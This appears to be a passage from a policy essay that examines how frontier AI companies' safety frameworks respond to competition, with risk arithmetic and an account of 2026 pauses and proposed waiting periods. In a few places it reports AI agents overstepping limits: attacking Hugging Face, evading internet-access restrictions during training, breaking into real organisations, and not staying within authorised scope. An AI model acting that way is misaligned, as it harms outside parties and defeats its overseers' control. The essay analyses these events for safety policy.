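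Companies often describe their own risk estimates in words. Two of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) are that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 5 percent and 60 percent gets a remaining risk of 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 percent. A reader who takes them to mean 1 percent and 75 percent gets 0.25 percent. Both readers might accept the risk from current models, but a front-runner comparing its remaining risk with a break-even figure would need to know which estimate to use.

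### How a rival's conduct can loosen the rules

The safety frameworks of the leading companies cover ordinary development and release. The rules below don't cover when a company may use its system against rivals, but they do address the related question of whether a company should relax its standards because others are less careful.

Anthropic's original policy did not depend on what competitors did. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not comply with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

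Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't.

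An appendix explains how competitors affect its commitments for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or that have probably contributed to a doubling of the rate of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
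| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind and careless | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row describes the front-runner's situation in the running example and does not appear in the appendix. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, so it has kept the option to delay without promising to use it.

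The strictest commitment may rarely apply, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In recent years, the top model on Epoch AI's index has typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. A company that is usually only weeks ahead will seldom have that evidence.

The policy includes some protection against convenient reasoning. If Anthropic justifies a decision mainly by comparing its own risks with those other developers create anyway, it has to publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, must then approve the risk report. Outside experts must review the report only if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.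 The trust can ask for a review in other cases.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar clause. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's. This wording may change. Axios reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it would rewrite its safety rules, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

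Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company uses them, and DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Unlike OpenAI's clause, this reservation can apply even if no other developer has released anything dangerous.

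These clauses are reasonable to the extent that they account for a developer having less to gain from waiting when a reckless rival is close behind, as the break-even formula also implies. But comparison with rivals can easily justify too much risk, because a developer whose system is safer than its rival's may still do better to keep validating it.

The comparison is even weaker for an ordinary release, which leaves the rival free to deploy as well. Suppose the rival will certainly deploy, at a 40 percent risk, and failures of the two systems are independent. If the front-runner releases its system at a 30 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

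1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58 percent

A successful intervention would have replaced the rival's risk, while the release adds 18 percentage points to it. Even at a residual risk of 8 percent, the release would add about 5 points. To justify the release, a company has to show that staying in the race reduces the danger in some other way, such as through better safety research or more influence over regulation, by more than its own system increases it.

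Two companies could also invoke such clauses against each other, each believing that the other is less careful. OpenAI's requirement that it stay more protective than its competitor would stop the two from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other only if someone could compare those safeguards fairly.

Critics regard Anthropic's change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely hold this view, and that some now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if Anthropic meant its commitment to be conditional on other companies, it could have said so from the start. The defence is that a promise to stop even if other companies did not might have made the world less safe. Even if the new policy is better,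 the old one failed as a limit set in advance, because the company removed it when competition made it hard to keep.

Anthropic also revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The July revision clarified that the threshold for automated research is not met if AI tools greatly speed up the work but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall rate of progress constant. This may be reasonable, since the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration. But because Anthropic can redefine the threshold, it can also decide when the strict standard applies.

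Anthropic may already be close to that threshold. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This is close to the doubling in Anthropic's definition, although the policy measures progress differently. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic has activated part of the policy, but this summary is not enough evidence to conclude that the competitor commitments now apply.

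### Delays that developers accepted in 2026

Developers slowed down several times in 2026, mostly after something went wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

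Anthropic also found that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. In August it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without losing its place. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company would wait for months because of an estimated risk, since visible failures had already made continuing embarrassing. A system that behaved well but had a hidden fault would not have prompted any of these pauses.

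On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. How much that would achieve depends on r, the monthly rate at which validation removes the remaining risk. At 20 percent a month, an extra year lowers a residual risk of 30 percent to below 3 percent. At 2 percent a month, the rate implied by Greenblatt's plans, it lowers the risk only to 24 percent.

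On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as "Part Two" of the September one. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

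According to WPXI, he called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. In the example, six weeks of validation would cut the residual risk from 30 percent to 23 percent. But with a median stay in first place of seven weeks, a leading model has about a 45 percent chance of being overtaken within six. The front-runner could then lose its chance to intervene, whereas an ordinary company would lose some customers and influence.

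Anthropic is pausing before training, whereas Bostrom recommends pausing once the system is finished. The earlier pause makes sense if the company fears that someone will steal the new model or that it will cause harm while researchers use it, and part of the extra time will go into computing systems that make theft harder. The company can still pause again once the model exists.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. The company had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community. The rise in share price is evidence against the assumption that shareholders will always force a company to hurry, though one day's trading can't show how investors would respond to a year's delay.

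Amodei also proposed turning some of these measures into law. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to help build more powerful ones, and he wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. At the example's rate of validation, waiting 14 days would lower a 30 percent risk to about 27 percent, 60 days to 20 percent, and 90 days to 17 percent. A law would also delay other American developers for the same time, so each would lose less ground by complying, but Chinese developers could still continue. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

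The political agreements of 2026 are weaker than his proposals. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A few days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States had announced an AI incident reporting channel and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help each government judge how close the other is to deploying something dangerous, but neither has agreed to slow down.
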